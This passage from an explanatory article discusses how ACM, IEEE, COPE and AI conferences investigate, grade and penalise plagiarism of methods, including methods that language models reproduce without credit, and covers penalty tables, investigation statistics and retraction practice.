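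The most useful questions are about details that independent work would be unlikely to produce. The speech paper's authors should be able to explain why they chose 37 passes, or show where the number first appeared in their drafts. A version history or their conversations with a language model may help. IEEE's *Submission and Peer Review Policies* require authors to name any AI system that generated content and identify the sections it contributed to, so an investigator knows where to look.

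If the authors reply that a model proposed the method, they still need to cite the matching source. Whether they should have found it themselves affects the penalty more than the correction.

### Deciding the case

For an unpublished conference paper, the program chairs lead ACM's investigation. ACM runs a text-matching scan if appropriate, but acknowledges that the scan won't reveal more complex forms of plagiarism. People also compare the papers by hand, and ACM's ethics committee reviews the claim with at least one subject expert.

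The chairs could require a citation or reject the later paper as unoriginal once they know that the image paper appeared first and contains the same method. A finding of plagiarism also requires good reason to believe that the method came from the image paper, whether directly or through a model. For a simple method, matching components are rarely enough. A shared error, an admission or a record that the authors gave the image paper to a model would make the case much stronger. For a long method such as the "resonance graph", in which every component has a counterpart, the match alone may be convincing.

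ACM's record suggests that even detailed complaints often fail. Of the 376 complaints it received in fiscal years 2017 to 2025, it dismissed 95 as out of scope or lacking evidence. It resolved another 183 and found a violation in 115 of them (63%). These totals cover all kinds of misconduct, so they don't show how often plagiarism claims succeed.

These investigations took 7.7 months on average, longer than a typical AI conference takes to select its papers. The chairs may therefore have to decide whether to accept a paper before an investigation establishes whether its authors committed misconduct. ICAPS allowed its 2025 organisers to reject a paper summarily even after the official desk-rejection period ended.

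### Penalties at ACM and IEEE

ACM has five levels of penalty, which depend mainly on how much the authors knew or intended.

| ACM level | Typical conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | A correctable mistake, or clearly no intentional misconduct | Warning, with a correction if the paper is published |
| II | A violation that may result from carelessness, for which the author accepts responsibility | Rejection or retraction |
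| III | Conduct that a reasonable person would have known was inappropriate | Rejection or retraction, and a one-year ban |
| IV | Intentional or repeated misconduct | Rejection or retraction, and a two-year ban |
| V | Egregious misconduct, or repeated significant misconduct | Rejection or retraction, a five-year ban and notice to employers |

At Level I, an editor can reject an unpublished paper or let its authors revise it. The bans cover publishing, reviewing and editing.

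IEEE instead grades plagiarism mainly by how much text the authors copied and whether they credited it.

| IEEE level | Conduct | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncredited verbatim copying of more than 50% | Public notice and a possible ban of up to five years |
| 2 | Uncredited verbatim copying of more than 20%, up to 50% | Public notice and a possible ban of up to three years |
| 3 | Uncredited verbatim copying of up to 20% | Apology and public notice |
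| 4 | Uncredited paraphrase of paragraphs or pages | Apology and public notice |
| 5 | Credited copying that doesn't mark which text is copied | Apology and a correction or retraction |

The fourth level covers paraphrases that change only a few words or rearrange the sentences. A thorough rewording by a language model doesn't clearly fit it, and neither does the speech paper's borrowed method. IEEE's definition of plagiarism includes ideas and algorithms, so a committee could still find a violation, but it would have to choose a penalty without a matching level. Oddly, authors who copy a quarter of a paper word for word risk a three-year ban, while those who lightly paraphrase all of it may only have to apologise and accept a notice.

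These levels are from the March 2024 edition of the manual. IEEE staff described "recent revisions to policy" in the talk *Adjudicating Different Levels of Plagiarism* (VenGraitis, 2025), so some details may have changed.

COPE's procedure has a similar gap. It defines clear plagiarism as the unattributed use of large portions of text or data, which doesn't obviously include someone else's method described in the authors' own words.

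ACM has punished people for taking ideas. In one case, a graduate student reviewed a conference paper, then ran experiments with similar techniques without telling their co-authors where the ideas came from. ACM barred the student for two years and retracted the resulting paper, but didn't penalise the co-authors further. Conference records could show that the student had read the earlier paper. Investigators will seldom have such direct evidence when a method came from a model's training data.

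### Copying by accident through a model

People disagree about how to treat authors who unknowingly submit a method that a model took from someone else's work. ICLR takes the strict view that the authors themselves have violated its code of ethics.

There are practical reasons to hold authors responsible for plagiarism even if they did not intend it. Otherwise, anyone accused could blame a model, and the chairs would find it hard to prove them wrong. Authors also choose to use the model, and only they can search for a source before submitting. The source's authors lose the same credit whether or not the copying was intentional.

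The case for leniency starts from Mossel's argument that misattribution is intrinsic to how models generate text. An author may search carefully and still miss a source that uses different terms, and specialised search programs sometimes miss such sources too. Punishing that author as a plagiarist would be unfair and wouldn't encourage a better search. But Mossel also expects many authors to assume that a model's answer is new, and those authors could reasonably have done more to check.

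Much of the disagreement disappears if the paper and its authors are judged separately. A paper that uses an uncredited method needs a citation, and perhaps should be rejected, even if nobody meant to copy the method. A ban should depend on what the authors knew and did. ACM's levels largely work this way. Authors who kept records of a careful search might receive a Level I warning. Those who made no search might fall under Level II or III, and those who gave a model the source paper and asked for a disguised version would belong at Level IV or above.

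Carelessness can be hard to distinguish from conduct that a reasonable person would recognise as wrong. One of ACM's examples suggests that ACM can be strict. Several undergraduates had used generative tools to make a reference list and hadn't checked it, and their professor admitted failing to supervise them. The conference desk-rejected the paper and ACM barred the professor for a year. But authors can quickly check whether a reference exists, while finding an unknown source that uses different terminology can take days. It would be reasonable to expect authors to make a genuine search for such a source, even if they don't find it.

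IEEE's scale depends mainly on the amount copied, so it makes less allowance for accidental copying. Its publications board can shorten or waive the ban for a first offender who completes a course on plagiarism within 30 days.

### After publication

If someone finds the image paper's method in a published article, the journal can correct or retract the article. For minor copying, COPE's *Plagiarism in a published article* (2006) recommends discussing a correction that adds the missing reference. For clear plagiarism, it recommends that the editor consider a retraction and tell the source's authors what the journal has done. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists clear evidence of plagiarism as grounds for retraction, and reserves corrections for small errors that don't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct.

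COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) state that retraction is meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors, so an editor can retract a paper without settling what its authors intended. But retraction doesn't suit every case of missing credit. For example, a correction to the imagined hospital team's paper could credit the image paper for the data-cleaning method and leave the new finding available. Retraction would make more sense for an article whose whole contribution came from an earlier paper, because there would be little left to preserve.

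IEEE keeps retracted articles in its archive and marks them as retracted. For violations that don't justify a retraction, it can attach a *violation notice*. A journal can publish an *expression of concern* to warn readers about a serious problem it hasn't resolved.

COPE's 2025 guidelines also list undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that can justify a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An editor might find this easier to prove than plagiarism, especially if the paper's authors admit it. But a retraction notice that mentions only the use of AI would not credit the authors whose work was reworded.

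COPE tells editors not to delay a retraction when authors or institutions are slow to respond, and recommends an expression of concern if an investigation will take several months. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that this guidance is still too vague. Grey thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision to retract, but it can now take many months. Until then, readers may keep citing the plagiarizing paper instead of its source.
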